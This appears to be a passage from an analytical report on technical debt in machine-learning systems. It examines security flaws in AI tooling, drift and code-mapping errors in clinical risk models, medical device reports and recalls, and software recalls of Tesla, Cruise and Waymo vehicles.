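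A related flaw from March was in a small SGLang script that replays crash records to help developers find bugs. The script also used pickle without checking the file, so someone who could alter a crash record could run code on the developer's machine. CERT/CC judged that the flaw would affect few people but could have serious consequences.

A hash doesn't solve this problem if the file was already malicious when its publisher calculated the hash. This attack differs from the training-data poisoning studied in laboratories, which changes how a model responds. A model loaded from a malicious file can give good answers while code hidden in the file copies passwords.

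CERT/CC does not say how many systems are exposed to either SGLang flaw and reports no attacks that used them. At the end of July 2026, it listed no patch for the Hugging Face one. The shortcut is clear and could plausibly lead to harm, but there is no evidence that it has.

### Packages from unverified sources

A typical pipeline installs dozens of packages by name from a public index. If a script installs the newest version of a package, it gets whatever is currently published under that name. An attacker can put malicious code into every pipeline that runs the script by taking over a maintainer's account or by registering the same name on an index that the installer checks first. The code runs with the pipeline's permissions, often before anybody has read it. Datasets that list training images by web address have the same weakness when those addresses lapse.

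Teams can avoid this by naming the exact version and checking its hash. Skipping these checks saves a little work at every update, because someone would otherwise have to change the version and hash by hand. Pinning a version can therefore replace one form of debt with another, since a team that doesn't make these updates is left with an old package and any known weaknesses in it.

According to *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*, Fixed Intel's automated summary of a recent CISA announcement, the agency added CVE-2026-33634 to its list because of malicious code embedded in Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. The summary also says CISA had evidence of active exploitation. Developers use Trivy to find known weaknesses in their software, so some may have been attacked through the tool they were using to reduce their technical debt.

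The Trivy case is weak evidence about technical debt, because it is unclear from the announcement whether the victims had skipped any checks. If the malicious code was in an official release, a team that checked the publisher's hash would still have installed it, and a team that had put off updating might have avoided it. Trivy also wasn't made specifically for machine learning.

### AI tools on the list of exploited flaws

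CISA's list includes several tools made for work with AI models, which is government evidence that these tools have been attacked. MLflow, which teams use to track experiments and store models, had a function that anyone could call without logging in. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the function checked the web address that a caller supplied but then followed any redirect to another address. An attacker could use it to reach services inside the company's network and read their replies.

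Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) lists earlier versions as affected as of 17 August 2026 and reports that CISA added the flaw to its list on 19 August. If the fix became public around 17 August, users had only a couple of days to install it before the listing, too little time to call running an outdated version neglect. The function that required no login is a better candidate for technical debt, but the record does not show whether MLflow's developers knew about it.

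Earlier that month, CISA listed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications around language models. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) describes how attackers could combine several functions to run code without logging in, and gives the affected versions as 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. The flaw therefore persisted through at least ten updates. CISA had already listed another Langflow flaw the year before, according to the headline of Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*.

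LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models from different companies, seems to be on the list twice. Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* reports that a flaw was added on a Monday, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports one added on Wednesday, 2 September. CVE-2026-42271 is a weakness in LiteLLM's own code, not a case of package tampering. A gateway is an attractive target because it usually holds the keys to a company's accounts with several model providers.

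The list had 1,715 entries in a mid-2026 copy, according to CIRCL's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, so these five make up about 0.3% of it. That share is a minimum because other entries may affect AI tools or general software that they depend on. For example, the additions on 2 September included Starlette, a web framework that many Python programs use. Judging whether AI tools are more dangerous than other software would also require knowing how many programs of each kind are in use.

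A listing shows that CISA had evidence of at least some attacks, but not how many. Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, writes in *KEVology* that people often treat it as a simple checklist of flaws to repair, which was not its purpose. A flaw's absence from the list is even harder to interpret. The missing login in Ray isn't listed, although the available evidence indicates that attackers used it over a longer period than most of these flaws have been public.

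### Are these just ordinary software flaws?

Most of these weaknesses could occur in any software. Programmers knew about missing logins and unsafe loading long before language models existed, and the CVE records classify the pickle flaws under a general category, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data". A sceptic could fairly attribute these cases to hurried programming rather than to machine learning.

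The setting does change what an attacker can gain. Training clusters contain expensive chips, and the second group of Ray attackers looked for machines with Nvidia hardware. A model's weights can also be worth stealing. One of the July flaws in SGLang could let an outsider copy all of a model's weights if the owner had not set up access keys.

Machine learning also creates more places for familiar mistakes. The security company Corgea points out that programs for serving models now include their own schedulers, internal messaging and systems for loading models and plugins. Developers may assume these components are private and check them less carefully than a public website, even though a change in network settings can make them publicly accessible. People also exchange model files much as they exchange data, even though some of these files can run code.

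Lumelsky blames the speed of the field, where developers care most about performance and readily reuse one another's code. He adds that AI coding assistants tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. Both explanations are plausible, but he gives no measurements for either, and his company benefits if people think the problem is widespread.

None of the reported attacks involved a false prediction. The Ray attackers mined cryptocurrency, which paid them immediately and required no knowledge of what the models were for. But someone who can run commands on a training cluster could also alter the data or the model, creating the kind of hazard that the imagined hospital faced.

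## Healthcare: follow-up studies of deployed models and device reports

Hospitals keep dated records of patients and their outcomes, so researchers can test a clinical model on data from years outside its training set. Regulators also collect reports of faulty medical devices. These records and reports contain more information about patients than software vulnerability records do, but few connect a wrong prediction to an injury.

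### Good rankings, wrong risks

A clinical model can be accurate in two ways, called discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is its ability to give higher scores to the patients who will have the outcome. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

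Calibration can get worse while discrimination stays the same. Suppose a model's predicted risks all become 1.5 times too high. The patients' ranking by risk doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC, and a team that monitors only the AUROC won't notice the error. But a patient with a true risk of 12% now gets a prediction of 18%, and if doctors treat everyone above 15%, they will treat this patient unnecessarily.

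Davis (2017) found this pattern in records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. She built seven models that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay, each with a different method, including regression, random forests and neural networks. She trained them on admissions from 2003 and tested them on the next nine years. All seven kept their discrimination but increasingly overestimated the risk. She also trained seven models on admissions from 2006 to predict death within 30 days and followed them to 2013. Of these, only the neural network stayed well calibrated.

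No doctor was using these models, so the results show how a stale model would have performed but don't measure its effect on patients. Calibration drift can also be harmless. Researchers evaluated models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis in 2024. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but the AUROC stayed steady and the models were no less useful for treatment decisions.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on intensive care records from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients admitted from 2017 to 2019. Of every 100 newer patients, about 11 had sepsis. With an alert threshold of 10%, the model missed one more of those 11 than it would have at its original accuracy, and it raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. At that rate,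 a large hospital that admits thousands of patients to intensive care over the life of a model would miss tens of additional cases.

Drift in the patient population is only one possible reason for such a decline. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical systems after their release and again found that calibration slipped first, while the AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. This decline was more closely associated with problems in the data supply than with changes in the patients' age, sex or rate of illness. More inputs were missing, data arrived later, and some features were no longer available in the same form. These problems often appeared before calibration got worse.

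This is some of the best evidence that the state of a pipeline matters in working hospitals, because late and missing inputs are typical symptoms of neglected data dependencies. But it is only an association. Staff on a crowded ward may enter test results late and also treat patients differently, so crowding could explain both the late data and the poor predictions. The study also doesn't show that anyone had put off a repair.

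### A new record system

A change in a hospital's software can make a model less accurate much faster than a change in its patients can. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied 21,877 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained models to use data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days.

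In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and every measurement got a new identification number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that had learned to use item 211 no longer received a heart rate, even though nurses were still measuring it.

A random forest's AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.29, enough to take a model from 0.80 to 0.51, barely better than chance. The AUROC for predicting long stays fell by 0.10. Retraining once a year on all the earlier records did not prevent the drop, because those records contained no item 220045. Only one model, a neural network designed to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data.

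The researchers then sorted the 181 measurements into 68 groups by hand, so that items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate, and converted the values in each group to the same unit. With this grouping, the AUROC fell by only 0.06 for deaths and 0.03 for long stays. Two automatic methods did worse.

An ordinary test would have missed the problem. The public version of these records has false dates to protect patients' privacy, so most researchers shuffle all the years together before dividing the records into training and test data. The training data then includes both numbering systems. Nestor and colleagues, who had special permission to see the real years, found that testing on shuffled years overstates how well the models would perform in use.

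But the experiment probably overstates what would happen in a working hospital, because it was set up so that nobody connects the new item numbers to the model when the record system changes. Staff who plan such a change for months would probably notice that a model had lost nearly all its inputs. They are more likely to miss a few wrong entries in the table that translates old codes into new ones. A mistake of that kind went unnoticed in English general practice for about seven years.

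### QRISK2: wrong codes in a heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. It is a statistical formula, much simpler than a neural network, but it depends on a data pipeline in the same way. ClinRisk developed it, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, the record system used by about 2,600 general practices.

Practices record diagnoses and treatments as short codes. QRISK2 used a code set called Read 2, but SystmOne used one called CTV3, so TPP had to match each code in one set with a code in the other. In Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said the fault arose because some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and because TPP then made mistakes when it matched the two sets. The MHRA (2016), the British regulator of medicines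 and medical devices, also found "code mapping errors" and reported that scores might be too high or too low.

The public accounts do not list the codes that were wrong, so this example is invented. Suppose the code for a patient's irregular heartbeat has no match. The calculator will treat the heartbeat as normal and may return a risk of 8% instead of 12%. Since 2014, NICE, the body that issues treatment guidance in England, has recommended offering statins to people whose risk exceeds 10% if lifestyle changes don't work. This patient's doctor might therefore never suggest them.

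Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that the error affected scores that SystmOne calculated from the patient's record, and searches that practices ran to find patients at high risk. The score was correct if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details. The online version of QRISK2 was also unaffected. The same patient could therefore have received two different scores on the same day, depending on whether the doctor used the automatic data feed.

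Scores could have been wrong from 2009 onwards. TPP identified the errors in April 2016 and disabled the calculator in May at the MHRA's direction. By 9 June, the MHRA had announced that the problem was fixed. TPP had created new code mappings with help from the MHRA and the national health data agency, and had rechecked the calculator. According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, the regulator also planned to investigate whether the tool had stayed active too long after the problems emerged.

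The MHRA's notice describes the number of patients affected as "limited" and the overall risk as low, but gives no figure. TPP estimated 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Geddes wrote that an average practice might have to review "up to around 100 patients", so TPP's total may be closer to a maximum than a count. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reports an MHRA estimate that 35% of practices could have been affected, which measures exposure rather than wrong scores.

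The number of patients who got the wrong treatment is much less certain. TPP told Digital Health that most errors were small and that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold, while Pulse wrote that thousands could have missed out on treatment. NHS England asked practices to look first at patients who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. Even these cases are ambiguous, because the new scores used up-to-date records. A score may have risen from 17% to 21% only because the patient had grown older since the first calculation.

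Reversing the error was difficult too. Some patients had started statins because of a score above 10% and now scored below it. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could calculate what their risk would have been without it. Geddes's letter suggested that doctors explain this and let patients choose whether to continue or try stopping.

The clean-up lasted well over a year. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient they reviewed, and gave them until 31 October 2017 to begin any treatment needed. If practices had claimed for all 260,000 to 270,000 patients, the payments would have totalled about £1.7 million. None of the notices or letters estimates how many heart attacks or strokes the errors caused.

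The QRISK2 case clearly meets two of the four conditions. The route from the wrong code to the score and the treatment decision is known, and the regulator confirmed that the mappings caused the wrong scores. The evidence of harm is weaker because it covers wrong scores and extra work but not injuries. The evidence of technical debt is weakest because a wrong entry in a translation table is an ordinary bug. The debt, if there was any, would be a missing check. Running a sample of patients through both the built-in calculator and the online one could have revealed the difference, but the public accounts don't show whether TPP had skipped or postponed such a test. The company did know about the errors after April 2016, so the weeks before it disabled the tool were a short delay in repairing them.

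### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The model, made by the hospital record software company Epic Systems, scores patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to possible sepsis. Its software stayed the same as the patients changed, unlike in the QRISK2 case, which involved a software error rather than a change in patients.

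*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 at four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The study used the same alert threshold everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
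|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column is unrelated to the model, because hospitals cancelled planned operations and so had fewer of the healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day. Nurses had 43% more alerts to deal with, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

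The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to a change in the patients. The number of alerts cannot confirm this, because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many of the patients were certainly very ill, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. An alert might have correctly identified a patient in danger but still been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis rather than a new virus.

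This was drift rather than debt, and Michigan maintained the model well, because nurses reported the problem and someone had the authority to switch off the alerts. A hospital without such a procedure would have had latent debt. The letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* includes a checklist for noticing similar changes, and one of its questions is whether new types of devices are collecting data upstream of the model. That question would have helped the imagined hospital with the new laboratory analyser.

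### A model that was weak from the start

The Epic model already had another problem before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figures. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model would have given the higher score to the patient without sepsis more than a third of the time.

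The main explanation for this result is the model's design, even though the result often appears in discussions of how models decay. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. If that is right, the developers trained the model to predict the wrong thing, and it would have been just as weak at release.

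A later test supports this explanation. When researchers gave the model only data from before a patient's first tests or treatment for sepsis, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the kidney models in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments had learned from the hospital's testing routine. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion comes too late to help, and fixing that would require a new model, not just maintenance.

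The age of the data may have contributed a little. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic used more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, so the data were at least three years old when the Michigan test began.

A model can also raise frequent false alarms while working as well as it ever has, and a hospital might mistake them for decay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested a sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays and found a good AUROC of 0.86, but about six false alerts for every correct one, because sepsis was rare. Of every 1,000 stays, about 33 involved sepsis, and the model caught 62% of them, or 20. It also flagged 12.4% of the other 967, or 120.

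### What adverse-event reports show

The main American record of problems with devices on the market is MAUDE, a database of reports kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Patients and doctors may report voluntarily.

Between January 2015 and October 2021, MAUDE received 266 reports about 25 devices that researchers could confirm used machine learning. The researchers assigned each report a main cause, and in 82% of them it was a problem with the data going into the device. That figure alone doesn't show that technical debt was responsible, although data dependencies are the form of debt that Sculley and colleagues worry about most.

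But most of these problems were mechanical. In 203 of the 218 cases, the device failed to capture any data, for example because a scanner stopped halfway, a part broke or an arm moved when it shouldn't have. One model of breast scanner accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 reports, less than 6% of the total, described a device that captured faulty data, such as an image with part of it cut off. Another 25 attributed the problem to the algorithm. The 82% therefore mainly reflects faults in X-ray machines, and it would be much lower if that one scanner had been more reliable.

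The reports described actual harm in 43 cases. In more than half of these, the patient had extra X-rays, usually because a scan had to be repeated. User mistakes caused only 18 of the reports, but 10 of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about problems with the device. Five people, for instance, used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor could detect an irregular heartbeat but was not meant to detect heart attacks.

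A few cases resemble configuration debt. A wrongly defined calibration curve in a radiotherapy planning system led to seven patients receiving too much radiation. In another case, an ultrasound operator used homemade settings instead of the manufacturer's, and the scan missed a leaking heart valve in a patient who later died. Nobody could say how much the delay in treatment affected the outcome. The reports link the failures fairly directly to settings, but they do not show whether anyone had known the settings were wrong or had put off checking them.

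Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and the researchers could not independently verify them. A manufacturer has an interest in blaming the user, and it may not know what happened in the hospital's data feeds. A report typically describes what someone saw at the bedside, so it rarely contains the code history or dated warnings that would show technical debt.

### Recalls

A recall is usually better evidence of a real fault than a single report. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to recall records from November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions.

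The timing of the recalls fits weak design better than slow decay. About 43% came within a year of clearance, before much maintenance could be overdue. Recent devices inflate that share, because a device cleared in 2023 had not been on the market long enough for a late recall. Devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation also had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. The law did not require a clinical trial for most of these devices, and the lack of one does not show how well the pipeline was maintained, though skipping it could count as a shortcut.

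At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls were unresolved, 20 of them for more than three years. These delays may reflect postponed repairs, but a recall can also stay open because the manufacturer hasn't reached every customer or finished the paperwork. The figures therefore don't show how many faulty devices doctors were still using.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) studied 903 devices and also found more recalls among those with no information about clinical studies. Devices with problems of incorrect use had an estimated 3.3 times the recall rate of others, but plausible values ranged from just below 1 to almost 11, so the difference could be due to chance.

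Lee and colleagues' cause categories don't separate faulty data feeds, overdue updates or security flaws from other faults, so their study can't show what share of recalls involved technical debt. A wrong measurement, for example, could come from a badly trained model, a dirty lens or a mismatched unit. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, although updates are the usual way to repair a pipeline. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

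### Missing reports and missing denominators

These records probably omit silent failures. If a scanner's arm hits a patient, everyone in the room knows. If a risk score is too low, the nurse gets no page and the patient's decline looks like the normal course of an illness, so nobody suspects the software or files a report. The records also omit low-risk devices that need no FDA approval. So the reports probably overstate the share of mechanical faults and understate the share of wrong predictions.

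Device reports can also overcount malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Cohen et al., 2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. One blood glucose meter had 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions, but many of those came from users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. That meter has more reports than all 25 devices in the earlier analysis, which left out glucose meters because their approval documents gave no sign of machine learning. The total number of reports therefore depends heavily on which products a researcher counts as AI.

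*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) gives a different total of 489 reports for 36 of 691 devices. The reports included 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because the FDA's records don't show how often doctors use each device. Suppose one device has 50 reports after a million uses, and another has 5 reports after 1,000 uses. The second device fails 100 times as often per use, despite having a tenth as many reports. Percentages such as 5.2% or 6.3% come from dividing the reports by the number of approved devices, so a scanner in 2,000 hospitals counts the same as a program that nobody has bought.

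### No recorded attack on a clinical model

The findings of these report and recall studies include no attack on a clinical model through a neglected component, but one would be hard to find because neither of their classification schemes has a category for security. The analysis of 266 reports divides problems into those with the device and those with its use, and the categories of Lee and colleagues range from measurement errors to physical and biochemical hazards.

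If an intruder changed a conversion table, any wrong scores that someone noticed would probably be recorded as a measurement error. The errors in QRISK2, which nobody was trying to hide, lasted from 2009 to 2016 in thousands of practices.

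## Driving: recalls, crash investigations and software bugs

American recall reports on automated cars sometimes trace a fault from a software update to what the car did on the road, which medical device reports rarely do. But the company responsible for the software writes the report, and it is required to describe the defect but not the engineering decisions behind it. Harm can also follow more quickly than in medicine, because a driverless car can act on a wrong prediction at once, while a wrong risk score affects a patient only through a doctor's decision.

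### What a recall report contains

When a manufacturer recalls a vehicle or its software, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, which publishes the report. The form has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect, the danger, the cause, the components, the order of events and the repair. It has no fields for tests the company skipped, warnings from its engineers or how long a repair had been pending.

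Recall reports have a field for the cause of the defect, but companies often don't give one. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, entered "NR", for "not reported", in a recall of November 2023. It did the same in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, about cars that braked unexpectedly, where it also did not name the faulty component. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, left the field blank in three reports from 2025 and 2026, though it gave part of the explanation under other headings.

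A software recall can cover many vehicles even if few of them ever showed the fault on the road. Tesla, Cruise and Waymo each estimated that 100% of their recalled vehicles had the defect, because each company's vehicles ran the same software. One Waymo recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but the company knew of only 12 traffic citations connected with the fault.

The date of a recall can also be misleading, because a company may release new software long before it files the report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted in May 2025, covers all software older than the 7 November 2024 release. Treating the filing date as the repair date would make the defect appear to last six months longer than it did.

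### Tesla: an update that disturbed two chips

Tesla gave the cause of the recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). On 23 October 2021, the company sent new software to customers who were testing an early version of its driver-assistance system. Their cars had two onboard chips, one of which slept while the parked car was in a standby mode. After the update, the chips could lose communication when the car left standby.

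The neural networks that analysed video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should have. As a result, they sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, which could set off a false collision warning or make the car brake hard for no reason.

Tesla did not explain how irregular timing produced a negative speed. The software may have compared pictures in the wrong order. Suppose a car ahead is 30 metres away in one picture and 31 metres away in the next, a tenth of a second later. It is pulling away at 10 metres per second. If the software swaps the two pictures, the car seems to be approaching at that speed, which could trigger emergency braking.

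Customers began reporting false warnings and braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. It restored older software on the other cars, switched off their warnings and emergency braking, or did both. By evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably, and on Monday they began sending out a corrected version. When Tesla filed the report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 vehicles had installed it. Justia's *TESLA MODEL 3 2017*, a copy of the recall notice, gives the total as 11,728.

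Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but a following driver might run into a car that braked suddenly. The temporary repair also created a risk because it left some cars without automatic emergency braking for up to about a day.

The report's evidence about coupling and cause is almost as strong as an experiment's, because it describes each step from the sleeping chip to the brakes and the engineers could produce the fault at will. But it contains no sign of an earlier shortcut. The fault came with the update, and Tesla had a repair ready in two days, so it looks like an ordinary bug. If Tesla had put off testing how its software behaves when a car wakes up, the missing test would be debt, but the report does not list the tests Tesla ran before the release.

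### Cruise: pulling over after the wrong kind of crash

Cruise issued a recall in 2023 after one of its robotaxis collided with a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October and dragged the person forward. According to the recall documents quoted by Fortune (2023), the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", meaning a crash from the side, and tried to pull over out of traffic.

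Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some types of crash, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise identified the collision detection subsystem as the component at fault. If a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car, that subsystem could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still.

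Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected systems. The company had stopped driverless operations on 26 October. NHTSA recorded that Cruise had updated its supervised test cars, which had people on board to take over, and would repair the driverless cars before returning them to service.

The rule about pulling over was a design choice that didn't save Cruise any work, and pulling over would have been the safer response in many crashes. Technical debt could have existed in the subsystem that chose between the responses, for example if Cruise had postponed testing it on collisions with people lying on the road. An internal test result or an unresolved bug report from before October would be good evidence of that, but the public filings contain neither. Cruise said it discovered the problem by investigating the crash, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless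 cars after pedestrian crash*.

NHTSA also separately investigated how Cruise's cars behaved near pedestrians. The file lists two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. These reports were about cars that came too close to pedestrians, so fixing that fault would not necessarily have changed what a car did after hitting someone.

The Cruise case therefore has the strongest evidence of harm among these recalls, and it is clear how a wrong classification led to a dangerous movement. The public record contains nothing on whether a shortcut existed beforehand.

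### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's June 2026 recall was its sixth, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Earlier recalls dealt with low-speed collisions with telephone poles, chains and gates. Two more recalls followed in November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Recorded events | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
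| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit obstacles in the road | Minor crashes | Newer software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive on past a stopped school bus | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update, now under review |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down but not stop for floodwater | One empty car drove into a flood | Limits on driving, with a final repair still in development in May |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones | 13 entries | Software update and operational changes |
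| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents, no collisions | No freeway driving, with a final repair in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Move off after losing sight of a police officer | One collision | Software update |

Most of the recalls covered every driverless car with the relevant software, so the number of recalled vehicles rose mostly because the fleet grew. The increase doesn't show that the software was getting worse.

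### A new prediction method and an old rule

The school bus recall is the clearest example of a change in one component altering another's behavior. American drivers must wait for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software also had features to stop the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

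These features caused no such trouble until the 20 August 2025 release, which changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that release, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

As a hypothetical example of such a change, suppose a car yields to a stopped bus whenever the estimated chance that the bus is about to move is above 20%. The old method puts the chance at 30%, so the car waits. The new method puts it at 10%, so the car drives on, even though nobody has changed the rule for yielding. This might happen even if the new method is more accurate on average, just as correcting a laboratory analyser can make a risk score that relies on it less accurate.

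Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the company deployed the release widely. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often, and traced the increase to this behaviour. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all the cars to prioritise staying still for the bus over getting out of the way.

This silent failure was revealed by counting how often the cars passed school buses, but only after the change had reached public roads. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem separately and opened its investigation after a media report about a Waymo that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus.

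The filing shows the coupling and the cause, and the citations are evidence of dangerous driving, though not of injury. It is less clear whether there was technical debt. The correction suggests that the old features lacked a firm exception for school buses. If engineers knew this and put off fixing it, the omission was latent debt, harmless until the prediction method changed. But perhaps nobody had thought of the combination, and the report does not show which is true.

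### Did the correction work?

The Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

That explanation cannot account for the later incidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations under review had happened after the company finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that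 it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The inquiry is meant to establish whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A count of violations cannot show whether the original fault remained or a different one led to the same behaviour. If the original fault remained and Waymo knew it, leaving it in place would count as technical debt. If the cause was a different fault, such as a failure to detect the stop arm, the later violations would be weak evidence about the first repair.

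### Construction zones and three withdrawals from the freeway

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones in 2026, despite two rounds of countermeasures. The company described the first events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures.

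On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and began updating the software on 16 June. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The company's report attributes the behaviour to software that sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second problem resembles the school bus and Cruise cases, because in all three the car did something that would have been sensible in another situation. The repair reordered the software's priorities, changed how it recognises construction zones, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one.

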